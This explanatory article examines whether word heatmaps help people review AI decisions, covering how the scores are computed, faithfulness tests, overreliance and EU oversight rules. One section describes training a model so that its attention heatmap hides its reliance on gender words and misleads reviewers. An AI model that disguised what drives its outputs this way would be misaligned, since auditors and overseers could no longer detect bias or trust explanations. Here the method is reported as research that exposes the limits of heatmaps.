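# Attention and Saliency Heatmaps as Aids to People Reviewing AI Decisions

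## What a word heatmap shows a reviewer, and how its help is measured

A word heatmap is a text in which software shades each word according to a score it computes from an AI model. Darker words have higher scores, and the score is meant to reflect how much the word influenced the model's output. Developers add heatmaps to tools that label or summarise documents so that the reviewer, who accepts, corrects or rejects the output, can see which parts of the document the output is based on. The idea comes from explainable AI, a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to the people who use them. Since at least 2019, researchers have run experiments to test whether such aids make people's decisions faster or more accurate, or only make people more confident.

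Epistemonikos, a non-profit for evidence-based medicine, runs a platform that many physicians use, and the articles on it need labels for their study design. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension to help with the labelling. The reviewer sees an article's abstract, with some words darker than others, along with the study type the model predicts (such as a systematic review or a randomised trial) and the probability it assigns to that type. The reviewer then picks one of five labels, which may differ from the model's prediction. *Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) describes a legal summarising tool that similarly shades text in the court case behind a machine-written summary.

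A highlight is any marked word or passage, whether the mark comes from a model, a search for evidence or a person. A heatmap is a highlight with gradations based on numbers.

### Where the scores come from

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones ("randomised" might become "random" and "ised"), and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The model then updates these vectors in steps, each time using information from other tokens in the text.

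Attention weights set how much each token draws on each other token. To update one token, the network computes a match score *s* for every token it may draw on, and converts the scores into weights:

*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The updated vector is a mixture of the other tokens' vectors in those proportions, so a weight of 0.60 on "randomised" means 60% of the mixture comes from that token. When specialists say that one token "attends to" another, they mean only this arithmetic.

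A model has a stack of layers, and each layer has several "heads" that compute separate sets of attention weights. A fairly small model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 sets of weights for every token. A heatmap can show only one shade per word, so its designer has to choose how to select or combine the weights. Carvallo and colleagues averaged over the heads in the last layer of their model, XLNet. A different layer could give a different heatmap for the same prediction. Researchers also dispute whether a large attention weight shows that a word influenced the prediction.

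Saliency scores are the main alternative. They estimate how much each input word influenced the output, without using attention weights. Three methods of calculating them are common.

A gradient score measures how sharply the output would change in response to a small change in a token's vector. Computing it takes only one extra pass through the network, but it describes only the effect of small changes. When a model is already close to certain, small changes barely move the output, so a word can get a low score even though removing it would overturn the prediction.

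LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) scores words using only the model's inputs and outputs. It deletes random sets of words from the document, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. Each word's score is its coefficient in that sum. Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same document can give somewhat different scores.

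SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Suppose a model puts the probability of "randomised trial" at 0.10 when an abstract contains neither "randomised" nor "placebo", at 0.60 with "randomised" alone, at 0.30 with "placebo" alone, and at 0.90 with both. Adding "randomised" first raises the probability by 0.50, and adding it second raises it by 0.60, so the word's score is the average, 0.55. For "placebo", the increases are 0.20 and 0.30, so the score is 0.25. The two scores add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. An abstract of hundreds of words has too many orders to try, so the software uses a sample of them.

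SHAP and LIME give a word a negative score when it counts against the predicted label. Attention weights are never negative, so a reviewer can't tell from a heatmap of them whether a word supported the label or counted against it.

### From scores to shades

Raw attention weights make poor colours. In a document of 4,000 words the average weight is 1/4,000, which would be invisible on a screen, so the software has to stretch the scale. Norkute and colleagues used min-max scaling, which gives the lowest score in a document a shade of 0 (no colour) and the highest a shade of 1 (full colour):

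shade = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

For example, a model might generate two summary words, "randomised" and "controlled", from the five-word source text "patients randomised to placebo daily". Each summary word has its own set of attention weights over the source text. The software averages the two sets, then rescales the result.

| | patients | randomised | to | placebo | daily |
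|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for "randomised" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weights for "controlled" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Shade** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| Nearly even weights | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Shade** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other nearly even weights | 0.195 | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
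| **Shade** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

"Randomised" is fully dark in the averaged weights, where it has six times the weight of "patients". It is also fully dark in the nearly even weights, where it has hardly more weight than its neighbours, because the rescaling stretches a gap of 0.02 over the whole range of colour. A careful reader might take the three half-shaded words there as a warning, but the last set of weights is just as flat and its shades are identical to those of the concentrated model. Min-max scaling makes at least one word fully dark unless all the scores are equal, so a dark word is no evidence that the model concentrated on anything.

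Averaging can also hide important source words. If a source word has a weight of 0.60 for one word of a 60-word summary and zero for the rest, its average weight is 0.01. The heatmap may then show it as almost white, even if it is a drug dose or a sum of money, the sort of detail a reviewer most needs to check.

Designers also make choices that the reviewer never sees. Norkute and colleagues smoothed their scores over a rolling window of five words, which spreads a single high score across neighbouring words. Their model supplied attention values for only the first 4,800 tokens of each court case, and they set all later scores to 0. Text after that point is white because it has no attention values, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for text that the model scored as unimportant.

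Heatmaps of newer language models still depend on these choices. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), a paper about questions whose answers depend on several documents, draws heatmaps from the attention of the answer's first token. It pools the weights by document and rescales them so that the documents' shares add up to 1 within each layer or head. The colours show how each share differs between two versions of the prompt, with red for a larger share and blue for a smaller one. The rescaling deliberately removes information about how much total attention a layer gives the documents. That suits the paper's study of how attention moves between documents, but a reader without the caption could think a red patch shows heavy use of a document when it marks a small shift in a layer that hardly used the documents.

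### What the shading is for

The simplest hope for a heatmap is that it will reduce the time reviewers spend searching the text. The court cases in the study by Norkute and colleagues run from 10 to 100 pages, and before highlights were added, an editor had to go through the whole case to validate a summary. For this purpose, a highlight only has to mark the passage the reviewer needs, whether or not the model used it.

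Developers also hope that shading will help reviewers catch the model's mistakes. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) write in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* that an explanation can help people reject a wrong prediction when it contains something illogical or at odds with what they know. If the medical tool labels an article a randomised trial and shades the word "random" in "a random sample of hospitals", a reviewer who knows the field will see at once what went wrong. But this works only if the highlights are faithful, meaning that the highlighted words actually drove the output. If the model reached its label by some other route, the shading can look sensible even when the label is wrong.

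One of Norkute and colleagues' two research questions was whether the highlights would increase the editors' trust in the system. Highlights are likely to be convincing when they are plausible, meaning that they fall on the words a person would have picked as reasons. Highlights can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse, so the aim of increasing trust can conflict with the aim of exposing errors. More trust is helpful on documents that the model got right but harmful on the others.

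### What EU law asks of the reviewer

European Union law will soon govern the quality of this human check for some uses. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page (text as of 27 July 2026), overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, given the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output.

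These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment according to the National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

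A provider could present a heatmap as one of the interpretation tools that Article 14 refers to. But if the heatmap led reviewers to approve more wrong outputs, it would worsen the bias that the article is meant to make them aware of. The Act sets no threshold for deciding such a case, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective as an open challenge. Finding out whether a given display helps requires measuring what reviewers do with it.

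### Counting right and wrong decisions

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines overreliance as failing to correct an AI's wrong prediction, and underreliance as failing to accept a correct one. A reviewer relies on the AI appropriately by avoiding both errors.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 documents, 80 of which the AI has labelled correctly and 20 incorrectly. Suppose also that whenever the reviewer rejects a wrong label, they replace it with the right one.

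| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong labels rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Underreliance | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 80% |

Accuracy has risen by two points, but the reviewer now misses 16 of the 20 errors, up from 10. Reporting only the accuracy gain would make the highlights look like a modest success. The highlights have made the reviewer more likely to accept both right and wrong labels, and less able to tell them apart. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels has shrunk from 37.5 points to 17.5.

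Accuracy rose only because so many of the AI's labels were right. At the same acceptance rates, highlights would raise accuracy for any AI that is right more than 75% of the time and lower it for any that is right less often. For an AI that is right on 60 documents in 100, accuracy would fall from 72.5% to 66.5%. In the original example, highlights prevent eight needless rejections but let through six more errors, so they do more harm than good if a missed error is more than about one and a third times as harmful as a needless rejection, as it often is in medicine and law.

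This is why good experiments report results separately for documents the AI got right and documents it got wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives an example, using plain-sentence explanations instead of highlights. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and by 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect on people's willingness to follow advice was no different for right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

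Not everyone counts every accepted error as a fault. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues cite a rival definition, from Fok and Weld, that judges reliance by expected performance. By that definition, if a model does better than people on a task, it is sensible to accept its predictions even though some will be wrong. A reviewer who would get 70 out of 100 documents right alone could get 80 right by accepting all the AI's predictions. But that reviewer adds nothing to the AI, and the organisation is paying for a check that does not happen.

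A stricter standard is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. In the example, the AI alone gets 80 documents right. A reviewer checking its decisions without highlights also gets 80, so the hours of checking don't improve accuracy. With highlights, the pair gets 82, which meets the standard if the reviewer would have scored lower without the AI. The same decisions would then show both complementary performance and 80% overreliance. However, a difference of two documents in a hundred is far too small to rule out luck. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes in its summary of earlier research that such pairs frequently fail to achieve complementary performance.

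### What to compare the highlights with

The left-hand column of the table is a prediction-only baseline, in which reviewers see the AI's output but no highlights. Without this group, an experiment cannot separate the effect of the highlights from the effect of the output. Suppose again that the reviewer alone would get 70 documents right. Comparing unaided reviewers with reviewers who had both the label and the highlights would show a gain of 12 points, but the label alone accounts for 10 of them. Relatedly, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that when the AI is much better than people at a task, anything that makes people follow it more will improve their results, so the experimenter cannot tell whether an explanation improved their understanding or only encouraged blind trust.

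The label should come with its probability, if the model supplies one. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues call this a simple but stronger baseline, and find that some earlier studies did not use it. A probability helps the reviewer decide where to look, because a label at 0.55 deserves more suspicion than one at 0.99. If adding highlights doesn't improve on the probability alone, a designer might as well show only the probability, which takes a second to read.

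Even with a good baseline, the table's way of counting overreliance has a problem, because people can make the same mistake as the model without following it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance was tested on 122 items about which the AI had low confidence. It raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The paper interprets this asymmetry as a sign of overreliance. But where the AI was wrong, people were no less accurate with assistance than without it, so many of their errors there may have been their own.

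Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, and then let them change it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures the result with two ratios. Relative positive AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative positive self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Cases where the first answer matches the AI's are left out because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. If the reviewer in the example first makes the same mistake as the AI on 6 of the 20 wrongly labelled documents, 14 remain. The reviewer keeps the correct answer on 10 of these without highlights but only 4 with them, so self-reliance falls from 71% to 29%.

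The two-step procedure may well make reviewers look more careful than they would be at work. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that having to commit to an answer first can itself reduce overreliance, and in most offices the AI's label is on the screen from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them used this procedure. Twenty of the studies also included novices, so the results may not apply to lawyers or doctors. Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, an attitude that people report in questionnaires, from reliance, which is behaviour. A reviewer can distrust a tool and still accept its labels because the queue is long.

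Review time is the other thing to measure, but it means little without error rates. A reviewer may be faster because the shading led straight to the right passage, or because the shading looked convincing and the reviewer stopped checking.

The time and effort needed to check the output may decide between the two. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh this effort against the ease of agreeing. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance when the maze was easy, but reduced it when the maze was hard and the explanation took much less effort to check than the maze took to solve. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. Documents are different from mazes, because participants could check a path by following it with their eyes, whereas a shaded word only shows the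 reviewer where to start reading. If the argument carries over, a heatmap offers little help with a text that takes ten seconds to read, and is most likely to help with a long document where a few lines are enough to judge the output and the shading falls on those lines.

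## Tests on the models: whether highlighted words drive the prediction

Researchers can test whether a highlight is faithful without involving reviewers, by altering the model or the text and measuring how much the prediction changes. If the darkest words in a heatmap drove the prediction, deleting them or moving their weight to other words should change it. A long dispute began with attention weights, because many papers had presented them as an explanation that required no method beyond the model itself.

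### Moving and erasing attention weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied an older, simpler design than today's language models. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer averages those vectors according to its weights, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The models classified film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, among other tasks.

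Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words, 100 times per document. The model gave one negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap suggested that "waste" was largely responsible. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. For this review, the weights they found highlighted "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01.

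This can happen because the document's score in such a model, before conversion to a probability, is a weighted average of the scores its words would get alone. Suppose "waste" alone would score −4.6 (a probability of 0.010) and "was" alone would score −4.5 (0.011). Moving all the weight from "waste" to "was" would then hardly change the prediction. An empty word like "was" can have such a negative score because the recurrent network has already mixed information from the rest of the review into the word's vector.

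Jain and Wallace also compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradient scores, using a correlation that is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. The correlation averaged 0.37 for long film reviews, so the two methods put roughly 68 of every 100 pairs of words in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that does not mix words. Gradients agreed much better than attention did with the effect of deleting single words, though Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the truth.

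There were exceptions. When a model predicted from a discharge summary that the patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these summaries strongly indicate diabetes, so the model needs to attend to them.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) erased attention weights instead of moving them. They set the highest weight to zero, scaled up the others to add to 1 again, and checked whether the predicted category changed. One of their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, with attention weights on whole sentences. Erasing the top weight changed the predicted topic in only about 9% of cases. The weights still carried some information, since erasing the top weight changed the topic when erasing a random one did not in 8.7% of cases, while the reverse happened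 in 1.3%.

A prediction can survive the erasure of a relevant sentence if other sentences also support it. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough for the prediction. Serrano and Smith therefore erased weights one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the prediction changed. A ranking that puts the important items first should need few erasures. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer erasures than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. The weights can therefore be a fair guide to which vectors matter but a poor guide to which words matter, because mixing adds information from other words to each word's vector.

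### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlation with gradients but dispute what the altered weights show. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each document, so no actual model had produced the rival heatmaps. For a film review of 179 words, the search could adjust 179 numbers and had to preserve only one output, so it would be surprising if it failed.

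"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all, by giving every word the same weight. On two news datasets, accuracy hardly changed. On one of them, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. The paper set these datasets aside, since weights that a model doesn't need cannot explain much. It also retrained each model from eight random starting points. The heatmaps were stable for film-review sentences, but for discharge summaries without diabetes they varied a good deal even when no one was trying to alter them.

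Next they trained a complete second model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This largely worked. On long film reviews, the second model scored 0.906 against the original's 0.902 with clearly different weights, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found by searching on single documents.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the rival model's weights were as meaningful as the original's by giving each set to a small model that processes each word separately. The small model had to use the weights it was given.

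| F1 score of the small model | Diabetes | Anaemia type | Review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights helped more than any others on three of the four tasks and tied with the rival model's on the fourth, so they must contain information about which words matter for the task. This is a weaker claim than that they show which words produced a given prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the rival models should worry anyone who wants one true explanation of a prediction.

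Later work has qualified the rival-model test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that forcing the rival to copy all of the original's predictions, including mistakes, pushes it towards the same patterns in the data, so the test may miss other possible heatmaps. It also notes that a very different heatmap might be a second valid explanation, since a text can contain several good reasons for one label. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the rival's weights to differ on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the ease of swapping heatmaps may be partly specific to simple classification tasks.

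Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret a heatmap. If it shows one possible set of reasons for the prediction, the existence of other sets is not a problem. But a reviewer may well assume that the model did not use an unhighlighted passage, and none of these experiments supports that assumption.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

A developer can also make the heatmap misleading on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose words that a model should not appear to use, such as "Ms." and "he" in a short biography, and added a penalty to the training objective:

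penalty = −λ log(1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the share of attention on the forbidden words and λ is the penalty's weight. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for a share of 0.50 but only 0.01 for a share of 0.01, so training pushes the share towards zero. The penalty does not prevent the model from using the words.

Pruthi and colleagues trained a recurrent model to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, using data they had skewed so that gender was a useful clue. The model's accuracy was 93.3% without gender words and 96.4% with them, and the gender words received 50.3% of the attention. After training with the penalty on attention to those words, accuracy was still 96.4%, but their share of attention had fallen to 0.08%. BERT, an early transformer model, gave similar results. The method did not always work, as the two simpler models lost much of their accuracy on one sentiment task when attention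 to the penalized words fell.

In a separate task, where models identified a person's gender from pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues examined how information from the pronouns reached the prediction. When they set the little attention remaining on the pronouns to zero, the recurrent model still got over 99% of cases right because it had copied the information into neighbouring words' vectors. The accuracy of a model that did not mix information between words fell to about 50%. That model had stayed accurate during training by enlarging the pronouns' vectors, so that even a tiny attention weight had an effect.

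Pruthi and colleagues then showed heatmaps of the surgeon–physician models to three graduate students who did not know about the work. The students judged whether gender had influenced each prediction, for 50 biographies per model. They said it had for 66% of the predictions with the ordinary heatmaps and for none with the manipulated ones, although both models relied on gender. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, giving the ordinary heatmaps 3.00 and the manipulated ones 2.67 on a scale of 1 to 4.

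Three students are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, and the answer to the question is almost obvious once "Ms." is no longer shaded. Still, the result shows that an attention heatmap doesn't prove that a hiring tool ignores gender. This matters more for auditors than for everyday reviewers, because it takes deliberate effort to produce a model with such a misleading heatmap.

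### Deleting words from the text

The tests so far apply only to attention. To compare highlights from any source, researchers usually delete words from the text itself. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, define two measures, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction:

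comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(highlighted words alone)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that an abstract describes a randomised trial. Removing the highlighted words lowers the probability to 0.40, while keeping only those words lowers it to 0.85. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is the second, 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because a small drop means that the highlighted words were enough on their own.

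The two measures can give conflicting results. If the abstract says both "randomised" and "allocated at random", and only "randomised" is highlighted, deleting it might lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, a comprehensiveness of 0.02, even though the word alone might be enough for the label. A highlight that covers the whole document has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but is useless to the reviewer. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compare methods at equal lengths, deleting the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the results.

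A more basic objection is that a text with words removed, or with only a few words left, is unlike anything the model saw in training. When the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40, part of the fall may come from the lost evidence and part from the unfamiliar form of the remaining text. Serrano and Smith had a similar concern about their own method, so they rescaled the weights after each erasure to avoid giving the model inputs of a kind "never encountered during training".

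A comparison with random highlights shows roughly how large the problem is. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, tested highlights on a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They divided each fall in probability by the fall from blanking out the entire text. In the example above, if a blank text gave 0.30, the total fall would be 0.60, and the highlighted words would account for 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%. In their experiment, deleting randomly chosen words accounted for 45% of the total fall, so a method that scored 50% would hardly beat chance.

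One remedy is to delete the highlighted words from the training documents as well and retrain the model, so that it learns from text with gaps. If the highlights marked important words, the retrained model should do worse. But it may learn to use words that the original model ignored, so the test is better evidence of how much information the highlighted words carry than of how the reviewer's system uses them.

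Which method does best can also depend on the test. Namazov and colleagues ran the retraining test because it compares methods at equal lengths. On the deletion measures, the method MaRC beat the method ISR, and both beat plain attention weights on comprehensiveness. On the retraining test, plain attention weights did best, followed by ISR and then MaRC. Someone choosing a display for a product could therefore accurately cite a faithfulness test in favour of any of the three.

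### Highlights that look right to people

These measures do not cover plausibility, which is whether the highlighted words make sense to a person. The simplest way to measure plausibility is to compare a model's highlights with words that people have marked as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues scored both plausibility and whether the highlighted words drive the prediction. The table gives their results for two of the datasets, film reviews and articles about medical trials. Agreement is 1 when the highest-scored words are exactly those that people marked.

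| Source of scores | Films: comprehensiveness | Films: agreement | Trials: comprehensiveness | Trials: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.417 | −0.002 | 0.506 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.385 | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.259 | −0.001 | 0.014 |

Of the three methods, attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. In the medical articles, attention fell largely on the evidence people had marked, yet deleting the words with the most attention affected the prediction no more than deleting random ones. The model performed poorly in that test, with an F1 score of 0.43, so it may have located the evidence without using it much.

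Developers can train a model directly for plausibility, by teaching it where people like to see highlights. This makes the model look more convincing, whether or not its labels are any better. DeYoung and colleagues cite an experiment by Strout and colleagues (2019), who trained a text classifier on human-marked rationales. People preferred its rationales to those from the same kind of model without such training. In the tests by DeYoung and colleagues, training on human markings often improved agreement with people, but this had little connection with how accurate the predictions were.

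Some faithfulness can be guaranteed by design. One model selects passages and a second model makes the prediction from those passages alone, so the highlights show all the text the second model received. They don't show why the first model selected those passages, and the predictions can suffer if it selects badly.

Namazov and colleagues studied the opposite mismatch, in which highlights score well on faithfulness but mean little to an expert. Their model was LEGAL-BERT, a small language model from 2020 that reached an F1 score of 0.77 on the task. A legal expert marked the passages supporting a violation in ten cases. A second expert, who did not know the cases, saw only the passages extracted by MaRC or ISR and judged whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there had been one. The second expert answered no to both questions in seven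 cases with MaRC and nine with ISR.

MaRC had the best faithfulness scores of all the methods on the deletion measures. Deleting the words it highlighted caused 78% of the possible fall in probability, compared with 62% for ISR and 45% for random words. ISR was close to random on sufficiency. The comparison somewhat favors MaRC, because MaRC searches for words that do well on these same two criteria.

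Many of the extracts were fragments, such as "on appeal . 15 . on 13", which joins the end of one numbered paragraph to the start of the next. Others stopped just before the legally decisive word. The human expert chose fewer, longer passages (91 against MaRC's 168) and still used fewer words in total. These passages preserved the order of events, which matters especially in cases about the right to a fair trial.

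This is one expert's judgement of ten cases, and the expert's task was harder than a reviewer's, because a reviewer sees highlights inside the full document and can read the rest of a broken sentence. Still, a reviewer who has to read around every fragment saves less time. Namazov and colleagues also tried to replace the expert with language models from 2024. The best model agreed with the expert only moderately on whether the passages were sufficient, and with so few cases the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to strong.

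### Tests on newer language models

Most of this evidence comes from recurrent networks or small transformers. Large language models have many more layers and heads, so information can move between words more times before the output. That gives little reason to expect their raw attention weights to be easier to read, but few studies have directly tested highlights on recent models.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why language models sometimes produce a word after being told not to, provides some indirect evidence. If attention showed what a model was using, failures might show less attention to "Do not" or more to the forbidden word. In the cases where most failures occurred, "Do not" received an average share of attention of 0.006 whether the model failed or succeeded, and the forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. A heatmap of these averages would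 look the same whether the model obeyed the instruction or broke it. Averaging over heads and layers may have hidden a difference in one of them, but many heatmaps also display averages. The paper describes attention as a signal of how information is routed, which does not directly indicate whether the model uses that information.

A newer approach tries to identify what the model detected in a word, as well as how much the word counted. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) object that LIME and SHAP score tokens without explaining why they are predictive. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a stock phrase.

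Dugan and colleagues applied this to detectors of AI-generated text built on the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they collected snippets of text and marked the tokens where the feature was active. They gave these to another language model, which described the feature in at most 20 words. To check the description, they had the model predict from it how strongly each of 50 documents would activate the feature. They kept only features for which the predicted and actual rankings of the documents correlated above a threshold, 0.7 in the main comparison. They then trained a simple classifier to make the decision using a weighted sum of those features.

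The strictly filtered classifiers lost little accuracy, and some did better than the original detector on unfamiliar text. On one such test set, a version built on the general-purpose Gemma model had an F1 score of 92.2%, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary neural detector. Because the decision is a weighted sum, the software can list each feature's description and exactly how much that feature contributed.

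This method marks tokens to help the labelling model, but a designer could show the marks to a reviewer as shading with a caption. Such shading would be limited evidence of which words drove the prediction, for two reasons. First, the classifier uses only the highest value of each feature in the document, so if ten words activate a feature, the score depends directly on only one of them. Second, the check on the descriptions covers whole documents, and a description can predict which essays activate a feature without predicting which words do.

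### What faithfulness can say about usefulness

Highlights that don't show what drove a prediction may still work well for finding a passage. The attention weights on the medical-trial articles failed the deletion test, but they would often have led a reader to the evidence that people had marked. Attention highlights have also saved lawyers time.

Catching the model's mistakes depends on faithful highlights, but a reviewer can still miss an error when the highlights are faithful. An expert may be unable to follow the highlighted fragments, or people may misread accurate shading. A faithful heatmap can also mark the right sentence when the model misinterprets it. For example, if a model reports an increase in survival from a sentence that reads "no significant increase in survival", a faithful highlight may fall on that sentence, and a hurried reviewer could take the match as confirmation.

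## How people read the shading

A heatmap can display a model's scores accurately and still mislead, because people's judgements of importance depend on more than the colour. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed people shaded sentences and asked how important one of the words had been to the model. The word's colour already gave the answer, but people's ratings also depended on the word's length, the sentence around it and how many sentences they had already seen.

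### Rating the importance of a word

In the first study, 50 crowdworkers each saw the same 150 short sentences from English reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don", and rated the importance of one randomly chosen word in each from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). Software generated the red shading at random, separately for each participant. The study presented the shading as the work of a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative, but no such model existed.

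A real model would give high scores to words like "horrible", so nobody could tell whether a high rating came from the colour or the word. Random shades are unrelated to a word's length or meaning, so if readers still rate long words higher than short ones, the difference must come from the readers.

To separate the influences, Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum:

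perceived importance = *f*₁(shade) + *f*₂(word length) + *f*₃(sentence length) + *f*₄(sentences already seen) + … + participant + sentence

Each *f* is a curve fitted to the data. The participant term accounts for some people's habit of giving high ratings to everything, and further terms allow pairs of factors to interact. Cut points then convert the sum into a rating. In the first study, for example, a sum between 3.29 and 5.15 corresponded to a rating of 4. The method can show that words in the same shade get different ratings and what the difference depends on, but not which rating is correct for a shade.

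Shade had by far the largest effect. Its F statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise, was 729, compared with 4.4 or less for every other single factor. So people mostly rely on the colour, and the other factors shift how they read it.

Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from the larger patch of colour behind a longer word, but they cannot fully explain the fall. Words got lower ratings in longer sentences, perhaps because readers who see a wide range of reds have no fixed idea of the darkest possible one. Ratings also rose gradually during the session and were still rising at the 150th sentence.

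Participants gave a word of the same shade a lower rating when other words in its sentence were darker. One participant counted four levels of highlighting, judged "Absolutely" to be the third darkest, and gave it a 3. This is a reasonable way to read a heatmap with min-max scaling, where a shade is meaningful only relative to the rest of the document. But it leaves readers with no stable sense of how much a given shade of red counts.

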